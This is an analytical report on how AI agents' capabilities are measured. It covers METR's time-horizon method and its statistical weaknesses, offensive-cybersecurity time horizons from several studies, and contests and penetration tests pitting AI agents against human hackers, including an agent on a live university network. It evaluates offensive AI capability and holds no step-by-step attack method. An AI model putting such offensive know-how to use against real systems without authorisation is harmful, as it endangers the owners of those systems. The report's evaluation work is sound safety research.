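METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, shows that an agent's 50% time horizon can fall when its success rate on short tasks improves. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and changed nothing else. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

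Until March 2026, METR's software made the problem worse by mistakenly penalising steep slopes, which flattened every curve a little more than the data justified. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, some of which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, generally within the existing error bands. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and testing how well each method predicted the missing results. The method that predicted best kept the logistic curve but gave every agent the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each agent, as METR does for its published figures, seems to add more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion, then improved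 the predictions further by allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty.

If the logistic curves for all agents share one slope, each agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon and adds no information. METR warns that even with separate slopes, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because better results on very hard tasks can lower it. METR agrees that a more flexible curve would be better, but says it has too few tasks to fit one properly and wanted a method people could easily understand.

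A comment on *How to Game the METR Plot*, another critical post, refits the curve so that it can level off below 100% success. Without the tasks of 30 seconds or less, the curve levels off at about 70% success on easy tasks. This suggests that the very short tasks keep the upper end of the curve high, though the commenter had not checked the work closely. METR found that dropping these tasks from its standard fit changes horizons by less than 10%.

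### Running out of long tasks

A horizon is well measured only if the evaluator has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than twice the length of the longest task.

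Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

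Errors in task lengths inflate the time horizons of the strongest models, since some tasks rank among the longest because someone overestimated them. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A statistical correction would lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

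METR revised its tests again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

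Longer tasks may not solve the problem. Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, whereas people can and usually should split a month-long project into parts. Because METR counts such divisible work as many short tasks, there may be few true month-long tasks to find. An agent that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep a project of any size moving if other agents handed out the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team rather than one person.

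### The people who failed

The people METR timed succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that in the other attempts people quit, handed in an incorrect solution or reached the eight-hour limit.

Suppose four professionals attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two still haven't solved it after 8 hours. METR would record the task as taking 3 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. The failed attempts don't affect this figure, whereas all of an agent's failures count in its success rate.

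METR leaves out human failures because many had little to do with the task's difficulty. That is a fair reason to exclude people who lost interest, but a poor one to exclude people who worked until the time limit. Including the failures raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, so METR's choice makes the agents look weaker. The 50% success rate that defines an agent's horizon is close to the overall success rate of METR's professionals, although some of them might have finished with more time or better reasons to persist.

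ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, METR's times for the long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the true trend would be steeper than METR reports.

### What a horizon does not mean

An agent with a three-hour horizon can still fail tasks that take less than three hours. The agent in the worked example fails one in five 36-minute tasks. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and on the example curve the 98% horizon is two minutes. That two-minute figure is unreliable because the curve is least trustworthy at its ends. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to solve, no agent could reach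 99% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, automatic marking and no colleagues to consult. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original set, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. They also did substantially worse in a later study when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

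None of the tasks METR had built by January 2026 involved going back and forth with a manager. METR therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year time horizon could work alone for three years or would need the feedback an employee gets. It gives most weight to the long-run growth rate of time horizons, which it estimates at one doubling every six or seven months, and much less to any single model's horizon.

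## How long are the hacking tasks that agents can complete, and by whose clock?

Between May 2025 and May 2026, four studies applied METR's method to hacking. They report time horizons from 6 minutes to more than 10 hours. Better models explain part of that range, but most of the rest depends on whose times the researchers used to measure task length and how much work they let the agent do before stopping it.

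### Six minutes or an hour

Sean Peters, a software engineer, measured hacking horizons in 2025 as a self-funded hobby project, using five sets of tasks. Two sets consist of short command-line tasks. Peters wrote the 200 tasks in the first, which take an expert 1 to 30 seconds. The 162 in the second come from a collection called NL2Bash and take up to 4 minutes. The other three sets contain CTF tasks: 100 beginner puzzles from InterCode-CTF, 50 university-competition puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, and the 40 professional-level tasks of Cybench.

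Peters stopped the agent after 15 uses of its tools on beginner puzzles and after 25 on harder ones. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes. OpenAI's small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of its larger o3 and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributes the difference to chance, since each model attempted each task only once and few tasks took longer than 10 minutes.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, estimated about an hour, ten times as long. They work at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI. They used the 62 challenges from Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day contest in March 2025 with 8,129 human teams. Four AI agents took part, and the best solved 20 challenges. The other three, which Palisade ran, solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact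 with an outside machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to do.

The older models have the longer horizon, so differences between the models can't explain the tenfold gap. Palisade's contest ended before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and before Google released the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Peters tested. Leaked solutions don't explain the gap either, because they would have lengthened the shorter horizon of 6 minutes. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the public tasks were in the models' training data, whereas the challenges in a live contest should have been new to everyone.

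### The fastest team's time

Peters had recorded human times for only one of the five sets, Cybench, and those were first solve times. On one Cybench task, for example, the first team to succeed took about seven and a half hours to gain administrator rights on a server that stores keys. Peters had hoped to collect similar records for the other CTFs, but most of the old competition websites were gone or no longer accessible.

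Peters set some times by hand, asked the AI model Claude Opus 4 to use them to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Cybench tasks served as the reference points for the CTFs, so any bias in their first solve times also affected the estimates for the other puzzles. Peters is not a security professional and relied more heavily on the AI as the tasks became longer and more complex.

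A reader of the copy of Peters's note posted on LessWrong, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, pointed out that a typical expert would take longer than the fastest team. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason why the hacking horizons were so much shorter than METR's horizons for software.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data put the typical difference between one person and another at a factor of 2.3, which allows a rough estimate of the effect. If solve times in a contest follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with that factor as the standard deviation, the fastest of 10 solvers would typically need a little more than a quarter of the median time, the fastest of 100 about an eighth, and the fastest of 1,000 about a fifteenth. With 100 solvers, a horizon of 48 minutes on the median solver's clock would be 6 minutes on the fastest solver's.

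This calculation also suggests that first solve times understate the median solve time much more on easy tasks than on hard ones, because an easy puzzle may have a thousand solvers and a very hard one only three. Several members of a team may also work on one puzzle together, which shortens the first solve time further.

For hard tasks, a first solve time can overstate how long the task takes. Peters notes that teams may work through a contest's puzzles one after another. If time is counted from when the organisers release a puzzle, it includes any hours that the first team to solve it spent on other puzzles or asleep. The 25 hours for the hardest Cybench task may well include both.

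### The time of those who finish

Petrov and Volkov timed people differently, using the method of Hack The Box, the company that runs Cyber Apocalypse. Hack The Box estimates a challenge's difficulty from the time a median participant takes between first opening it and submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov describe the result as about an hour of effort for a median participant, but in the caption to their chart of the horizon, they refer to the top 1% of human teams.

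They checked how much this choice matters by recalculating the horizon with different percentages of the leading teams as the experts. The estimates kept a similar order of magnitude, but they could still differ severalfold. The check also did not come close to using a first solve time. The top 1% of 8,129 teams is about 81 teams, and the typical team in that group is slower than the fastest team.

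A median solve time leaves out every team that gave up, and only 3,994 of the registered teams solved anything. If 1,000 teams open an easy challenge and 900 solve it, the median solver is a fairly ordinary entrant. Suppose instead that 1,000 teams open a hard challenge and only 40 solve it, in a median time of three hours. The ordinary entrant never finished and so has no solve time, and the median solver did better than about 98% of the teams that tried.

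The human times on harder challenges therefore come from more skilled people. This makes hard challenges look shorter than they would be for a typical participant, which shortens the agent's horizon. METR's method has a similar bias because it discards failed attempts, but METR at least chooses and pays the people it times, whereas anyone can enter an open contest and leave after ten minutes.

Contest times can also overstate the time participants spend working on a challenge. The clock keeps running while they eat, sleep or turn to one of the other 61 challenges. A person who opens a puzzle on Friday evening and solves it on Saturday morning may have worked on it for two hours or for twelve. Petrov and Volkov don't correct for this, and probably couldn't without activity records.

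### What else separates the two figures

Peters and Palisade also gave their agents very different chances to succeed. Peters's agents could use their tools only 25 times, which left little room to recover from a bad start. Palisade reports no such cap for the contest entries, and the team behind the best agent had spent about 500 hours developing it. Palisade held the contest partly to see how well outside teams could make existing models perform, because it suspected that evaluators often underestimate what a model can do.

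They had some evidence for this from InterCode-CTF, one of the sets Peters used. The original 2023 study reported success rates of up to 40%. Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of work on its agent, but it used a newer model, GPT-4o, which may account for some of the gain. Peters used a simple, general-purpose agent with one attempt per task, and acknowledges that the prompts and caps could have biased the scores.

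Peters suggests two more reasons for the short horizon. Hacking often requires long exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attack, whereas a programmer usually has more chances to find and fix a mistake. These differences might explain why agents did worse at hacking than at METR's software tasks, but not why Palisade's agents did better than Peters's, since both groups of agents were hacking.

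Nobody has run the same agents on both sets of tasks, or timed both sets in the same way, so how much of the gap each difference explains is unknown. The rough calculation above suggests that the clock alone could account for most of the gap, and the cap on tool use also widens it. If horizons double every five months, a tenfold gap is equivalent to nearly 17 months of progress.

### Professionals reconsider the times

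Peters later repeated the study with Jack Payne, and the project led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. In an update on their plans, Peters listed the first version's main weaknesses: each model had only one attempt, the human times depended heavily on AI, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. Peters and Payne planned three to five attempts per task, estimates from a paid professional, and two new sets of tasks built around vulnerabilities in real software.

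Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes results from the final study, which used 291 tasks from seven sets, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, which Lyptus describes as roughly half a working day for a professional. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds that the agents had a budget of 2 million tokens.

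The professionals calibrated estimates because timing every task would have cost far more. Payments to the expert participants came to about $10,000, according to Peters's progress note on *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the Manifund grant page for part of this work. Lin and colleagues paid their penetration testers up to $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, $10,000 buys 50 hours, enough for one person to attempt seven of the longest tasks once each.

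If the 6-minute horizon of mid-2025 had kept doubling every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the two leading models in the Lyptus study came out. Lyptus measured a horizon ten times as long. Some of the difference was real progress. Peters cites OpenAI figures showing that success on CVE-Bench, one of the new task sets, rose from 40% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later. But Lyptus also changed how it measured the time humans need for each task.

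*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an outside summary of the Lyptus study, gives the range of human times for each set. Five of the sets also appear in Peters's original study.

| Set of tasks | Human times in Peters's 2025 study | Human times in the Lyptus study |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (Peters's own commands) | 1 second to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
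| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 minutes to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Almost every time has gone up. The shortest beginner puzzle went from 10 seconds to four and a half minutes, and the shortest Cybench task from 2 minutes to 37. Lyptus used fewer tasks overall, so it may have dropped some of the quickest, which would raise the shortest times but not the longest. The longest times also rose, elevenfold for Peters's own commands and fourfold for the beginner puzzles. Unless Lyptus added harder tasks to these sets, the new estimates must be longer for the same work.

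Cybench is the exception, since its longest time fell from 25 hours to 6.3 hours. This fits the idea that first solve times are too short for easy puzzles and sometimes too long for hard ones, although Lyptus may have left out the hardest task. If the professionals' estimates are more accurate, agents in mid-2025 could complete tasks considerably longer than 6 minutes, and Palisade's estimate of an hour was closer to the truth.

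The new estimates also have weaknesses. A professional who estimates how long a puzzle would take while consulting a record of someone solving it may forget how much time goes on ideas that lead nowhere. METR's figures for software suggest that about one expert estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Such errors partly cancel out over 291 tasks if they are independent, but not if ten people from the same profession share a habit of guessing too high or too low.

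### AISI times a third of its tasks

Of the four studies, AISI's relies most on measured human times, with timed attempts for just over a third of its tasks. The tasks come from AISI's own collection of self-contained problems, which test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, so even this study's human times are least reliable for the tasks that test the best models.

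AISI's headline figures also use a stricter standard, an 80% chance of success. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The 3.1 hours from Lyptus is about twelve times as long, but it describes a different model at a different level of reliability.

The AISI and Lyptus estimates can be roughly compared. In METR's original results for software, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If the same ratio holds for AISI's tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of between 64 and 96 minutes. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, and projecting back about four months from GPT-5.3 Codex at that rate gives a little under two hours for a leading model of the same date as Sonnet 4.5. Lyptus notes that GPT-5.3 Codex was above the trend line, so the line itself would give a shorter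 horizon. Although the two groups used different tasks and experts, their estimates agree to within a factor of about two.

| Study | Tasks | Human clock | Limit on the agent | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 552, from five sets | First solve times for Cybench, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | 15 or 25 tool uses on CTFs, one attempt | 6 minutes at 50% |
| Petrov and Volkov | 62 contest challenges | Successful entrants, from opening a challenge to submitting its flag | None reported | About 1 hour at 50% |
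| Lyptus Research | 291, from seven sets | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.1 and 3.2 hours at 50% |
| AISI | Its own self-contained tasks, up to 12 hours long | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI could not determine an upper limit for the two strongest models in its May 2026 post, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

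### Five times the tokens, three times the horizon

Lyptus also tested the effect of a larger token budget. According to The Decoder, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured against the same human task times.

The longer horizon is 3.4 times the shorter one, or 1.76 doublings. That is equivalent to ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months, or more than 17 months at the slower rate since 2019 of one doubling every 9.8 months. A reader who compared a 2025 model tested with 10 million tokens against a 2026 model tested with 2 million could therefore miss most of a year's improvement.

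However, the larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. According to the outside summary, Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which means that the tasks it had solved kept their original results. The model would probably have solved some of the failed tasks on a second attempt even with the old budget, and the rerun could not turn any of its successes into failures.

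The benefit of a second attempt depends on how random the failures were. If every task is either within the model's ability or beyond it, a repeat with the same token budget changes nothing and the horizon stays at 3.1 hours. At the other extreme, if attempts at a task are independent and have the same odds of success, a task that the model solves 29% of the time has a 50% chance of being solved at least once in two attempts. On a curve with METR's average slope of 0.6, tasks with a 29% success rate are 2.8 times as long as those with a 50% rate, so a second attempt with the same token budget would lengthen the horizon to 8.6 hours.

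The truth is probably between these extremes and nearer the first. In METR's tests of GPT-5, only about a third of the tasks near the model's horizon gave mixed results. If the same holds here, and the model has an even chance of success on each attempt at those tasks, a second attempt raises the overall success rate near the horizon from 50% to 58%. On the same curve, this makes the horizon about 1.5 times longer, or 4.6 hours. More tokens would then explain the rise from 4.6 to 10.5 hours, which is 1.2 doublings, or about seven months of progress.

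AISI's estimates of token use give a rough check. An hour-long task takes about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task. At that rate, five times the tokens would lengthen the tasks agents can complete by a factor of about 2.6, close to the factor of 2.3 left for tokens in the calculation above. The close match is partly luck, since both figures rest on broad averages, but it suggests that the token budget has a large effect even after allowing for the second chance.

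The 10.5-hour horizon also warrants caution because it depends on extending the fitted curve past the last data point. No task in the Lyptus study takes longer than 6.8 hours, according to the ranges in the outside summary. The rerun directly shows that, with the larger budget and a second chance, GPT-5.3 Codex solved many of the long tasks it had previously failed.

Lyptus could separate the effects with either of two additional tests. It could rerun the same failures with the original 2 million tokens, to see how many the model solves just by trying again. Or it could run every task from scratch with 10 million tokens, including those the model had already solved.

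AISI reports that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, the most recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. On its cyber ranges, performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A published horizon is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than to an estimate of its limit.

### How fast the horizons grow

A uniform error in the human times doesn't change the doubling time, so doubling times should agree better than the horizons themselves, and for the period since 2024 they do. Lyptus finds a doubling every 5.7 months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. These rates still lead to quite different forecasts, since a horizon that doubles every 5.7 months grows 4.3-fold in a year and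 one that doubles every 4.2 months grows 7.2-fold.

The long-run figures agree less well. Peters found that the length of hacking tasks agents can complete doubled every five months between 2019 and mid-2025. Lyptus found that it has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, although Lyptus used many of the same tasks and Peters was one of its researchers.

The new human times probably explain much of this difference. They rose nearly twentyfold or more for the easiest CTFs but rose only slightly or fell for the hardest, so fewer doublings separate the tasks that old models could do from those that new models can do. Working backwards from 6 minutes at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2, the oldest model, a horizon of about 0.03 seconds. In the Lyptus chart that The Decoder reproduces, GPT-2 starts at about 30 seconds.

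Both figures are hard to believe. METR put GPT-2's horizon for software at 2 seconds, and there is no obvious reason why its horizon for hacking should be fifteen times longer. Peters reasonably gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zeros on the CTFs without running them, so their horizons came entirely from commands that take people seconds. On tasks this short, someone has to decide whether an expert needs one second or five to type a familiar command, and that decision can change the slope of a seven-year trend. If GPT-2 had started at 2 seconds in the Lyptus study, the doubling time calculated from only the oldest and newest models would be almost a third shorter.

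In November 2025, AISI estimated that both 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI attributes the change to faster progress. Its post gives a starting point of late 2024 for the newer estimate but none for the older one, so a different choice of period may also have contributed, as it did when METR restricted its own trend to recent years.

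AISI recalculated the newer estimate with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore does not depend on any single model's result, but this check would not reveal problems with the tasks or the human times, which were the same in every calculation. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster rate or a one-off jump.

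Fixed token budgets probably make progress look slower than it is. When one model was rerun with 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which Lyptus researchers say suggests they are underestimating the rate of progress. The rerun doesn't establish this on its own, because if older models had gained just as much from the larger budget, every horizon would be 3.4 times longer and the doubling time would be the same. However, AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, and that raising the cap changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

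Lyptus also used its trend to estimate how quickly these abilities reach models that anyone can download. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. That lag equals the recent doubling time, so GLM-5 could complete tasks about half as long as those the leading closed models could complete at the time. The lag is less sensitive to the choice of clock than a horizon in hours, because open and closed models are measured against the same human times.

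The strongest models in these four studies date from spring 2026, and newer models are much more capable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas AISI reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results can't be converted into time horizons in hours, because AISI calculates those only from the self-contained tasks.

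## What happens when agents and people attack the same targets?

A time horizon relies on human times that were recorded or estimated separately, often long before the agent ran. In a direct contest, agents and people attempt the same tasks during the same few days, so nobody has to estimate how people would have done. The result still depends on how many human entrants seriously tried and how much help the agents got from their operators.

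### Twentieth out of how many?

Palisade Research and Hack The Box held AI vs. Humans, an open 48-hour contest, in March 2025. It consisted of 20 cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that entrants could solve on their own computers without attacking a remote machine. Petrov and Volkov aimed for a difficulty at which one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half the puzzles, but four of the seven agents in Palisade's results solved 19. Cybersecurity AI (CAI), from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, placed highest among the agents, at 20th overall. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19.

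Hack The Box describes the field as 403 human teams. Petrov and Volkov give 403 as the number of all registered teams, of which only 158 (152 human and 6 AI) solved anything. The same rank looks much more impressive out of 403 teams than out of 158.

| Agent and rank | Among 403 registered teams | Among 158 teams that solved a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, 20th | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| Anthropic's Claude, 30th | Top 7% | Top 19% |
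| Palisade's weakest agent, 66th | Top 16% | Top 42% |

The other 245 teams solved nothing. Some may have tried hard, but others may never have opened a file, and finishing above a team that didn't take part isn't evidence of skill.

Small differences in speed also moved teams many places in the ranking. Nineteen human teams solved all 20 puzzles, so CAI was the fastest of the teams that missed one. A researcher at Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late because of a house move, and the company calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. Every AI team failed on the same puzzle, which only about 14% of the participating human teams solved.

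Several of the top-ranked people told Palisade that they were experienced competitors who already knew the standard techniques for such puzzles, so the group was not typical of security staff.

### Fast starts

Agents tend to score most of their points early, so their rank depends on when someone reads the scoreboard. A week after AI vs. Humans, CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, the contest Palisade used for its one-hour horizon. CAI ranked 22nd after three hours, when its operators stopped it, and 859th of 8,129 teams when the contest ended days later. Neither rank is a fair measure, because many human teams had probably barely begun after three hours, and CAI had been idle for days by the end.

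CAI ran for longer in a contest on industrial control systems run by the security company Dragos. According to Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, it led more than 1,200 teams after seven to eight hours and finished sixth after 48 hours. The researchers, who work at Alias Robotics, attribute the drop to their decision to pause CAI at 24 hours. The pause is only part of the explanation, because CAI scored its last points after 20.3 hours and then ran for more than three hours without scoring again.

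Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than elite human teams. They compare its points per hour with the average of five leading teams, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach that score. CAI was 18% faster than the average of the other four and only 3% faster than the quickest.

Claude followed a similar pattern at an invitation-only contest for technology companies in June 2025. It solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth of about 180 teams, then solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. In April 2025, it had solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, though about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

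Those models are old now, but stronger ones have not always beaten the best people. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the Codegate finals in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

### The people behind the AI teams

Hack The Box held a larger contest, NeuroGrid, over 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 challenges across nine areas of security and four difficulty levels. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human teams (46%) and 87 AI teams (about 73%) solved at least one.

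People oversaw the AI teams, which Hack The Box calls both "AI-agent" and "AI-augmented" teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes overseeing one of them. 0ca's agent came fifth among the AI teams, with 38 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). 0ca solved nothing by hand, but launched the agents, watched for them to stop, and encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up. This help mattered, because an agent that gives up with nobody watching scores no more points.

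CAI won the AI side of NeuroGrid with 41 flags. Palisade presented AI vs. Humans as a contest for fully autonomous agents, but *CAI* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, describes its set-up there as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision.

The best human team at NeuroGrid solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. On average, though, the AI teams did much better. Hack The Box's headline figure is an AI solve rate 3.2 times the human rate. To calculate it, the company divides the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human teams that did, then averages the 36 ratios. A challenge solved by 6% of AI teams and 1% of human teams has a ratio of 6, while one solved by 80% of AI teams and 40% of human teams has a ratio of 2, even though its gap in percentage points is eight times as wide.

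Hack The Box also reports that, among teams with at least one solve, AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. If those are averages per team, then across all active teams, AI teams solved about 20% and human teams about 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The remaining difference from 3.2 presumably comes from averaging ratios. So the AI advantage is 1.7 or 3.2 depending on whether the comparison includes teams that solved nothing and how it calculates the average.

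The advantage shrank to 1.69 among the top 5% of each side. By difficulty, it was 2.4 on the very easy challenges, 3.9 on the medium ones, where it peaked, and 3.0 on the hard ones. There were three challenges that no AI team solved. Anyone curious could register a human team, but an AI team needed someone who could connect an agent to the contest, and such people probably know more about hacking than the average entrant.

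### Ten professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues tested ten paid penetration testers, which avoids the problem of casual entrants. Their agent, ARTEMIS, worked on the same university network of about 8,000 machines and started with the same student-level access. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several companies' models for the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the testers to spend.

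The mixed-model version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, and 9 (82%) were valid. The GPT-5 version came seventh. It also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-placed professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
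| Third-placed professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Fourth-placed professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |

The severity score ranges from 1 point for an informative finding to 8 for a critical weakness. The complexity score adds the difficulty of detecting a weakness to the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who confirms a weakness without exploiting it gets the detection points minus a fifth of the exploitation points. Lin and colleagues chose this scheme to reward technically difficult work, whereas ordinary penetration testing favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

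The mixed-model version's second place does not depend much on those choices. It also ranks second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. But the formula does not deduct points for false reports, which take a client time to check. For example, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had accepted its request but then sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. Most of the professionals submitted no false reports.

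ARTEMIS could not operate graphical programs, so it missed a serious weakness, reachable through a web page, that eight of the ten professionals found. The same limitation helped it once, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals breached. The professionals' browsers refused to load the server's outdated page, but ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

ARTEMIS could fit more work into the ten hours than a professional could, because it ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average and eight at its peak. That amounts to roughly 28 hours of agent work. It could also assign a sub-agent as soon as a scan turned up something promising, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

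Six other combinations of model and scaffold did much worse on the same network. Three found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled. The best of the six, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, outscored only two people. The claim that "AI beat nine out of ten professionals" is therefore true of only one of the eight set-ups.

The conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which may suit people better than ten hours does. The winner had an advantage from studying the network from outside before the official start. Because only ten people took part, replacing one of them could have moved ARTEMIS up or down a place, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests.

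### Chatbots in human hands

Most novice hackers will now ask an AI for help, so a person working alone may be the wrong comparison. RAND, an American research institute, tested novices and more technical people on CTF puzzles, with up to eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. The participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to their results.

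In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

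The later test used newer models and ran them as agents, so nobody had to carry commands and results between a chat window and the target. Sperisen and colleagues did not test the new models as chatbots or the old ones as agents, so they can't tell how much each change contributed. One model also saved time by building on progress that a different model had left behind on the target. The separate contributions matter little for judging whether novices have become more dangerous, because anyone who can install Claude Code gets both the newer models and the agent.

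Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, using 17 unpublished challenges. They held a 24-hour contest on a university campus and gave 41 of the 95 participants an AI assistant. They also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about a fifth of the people's total working time.

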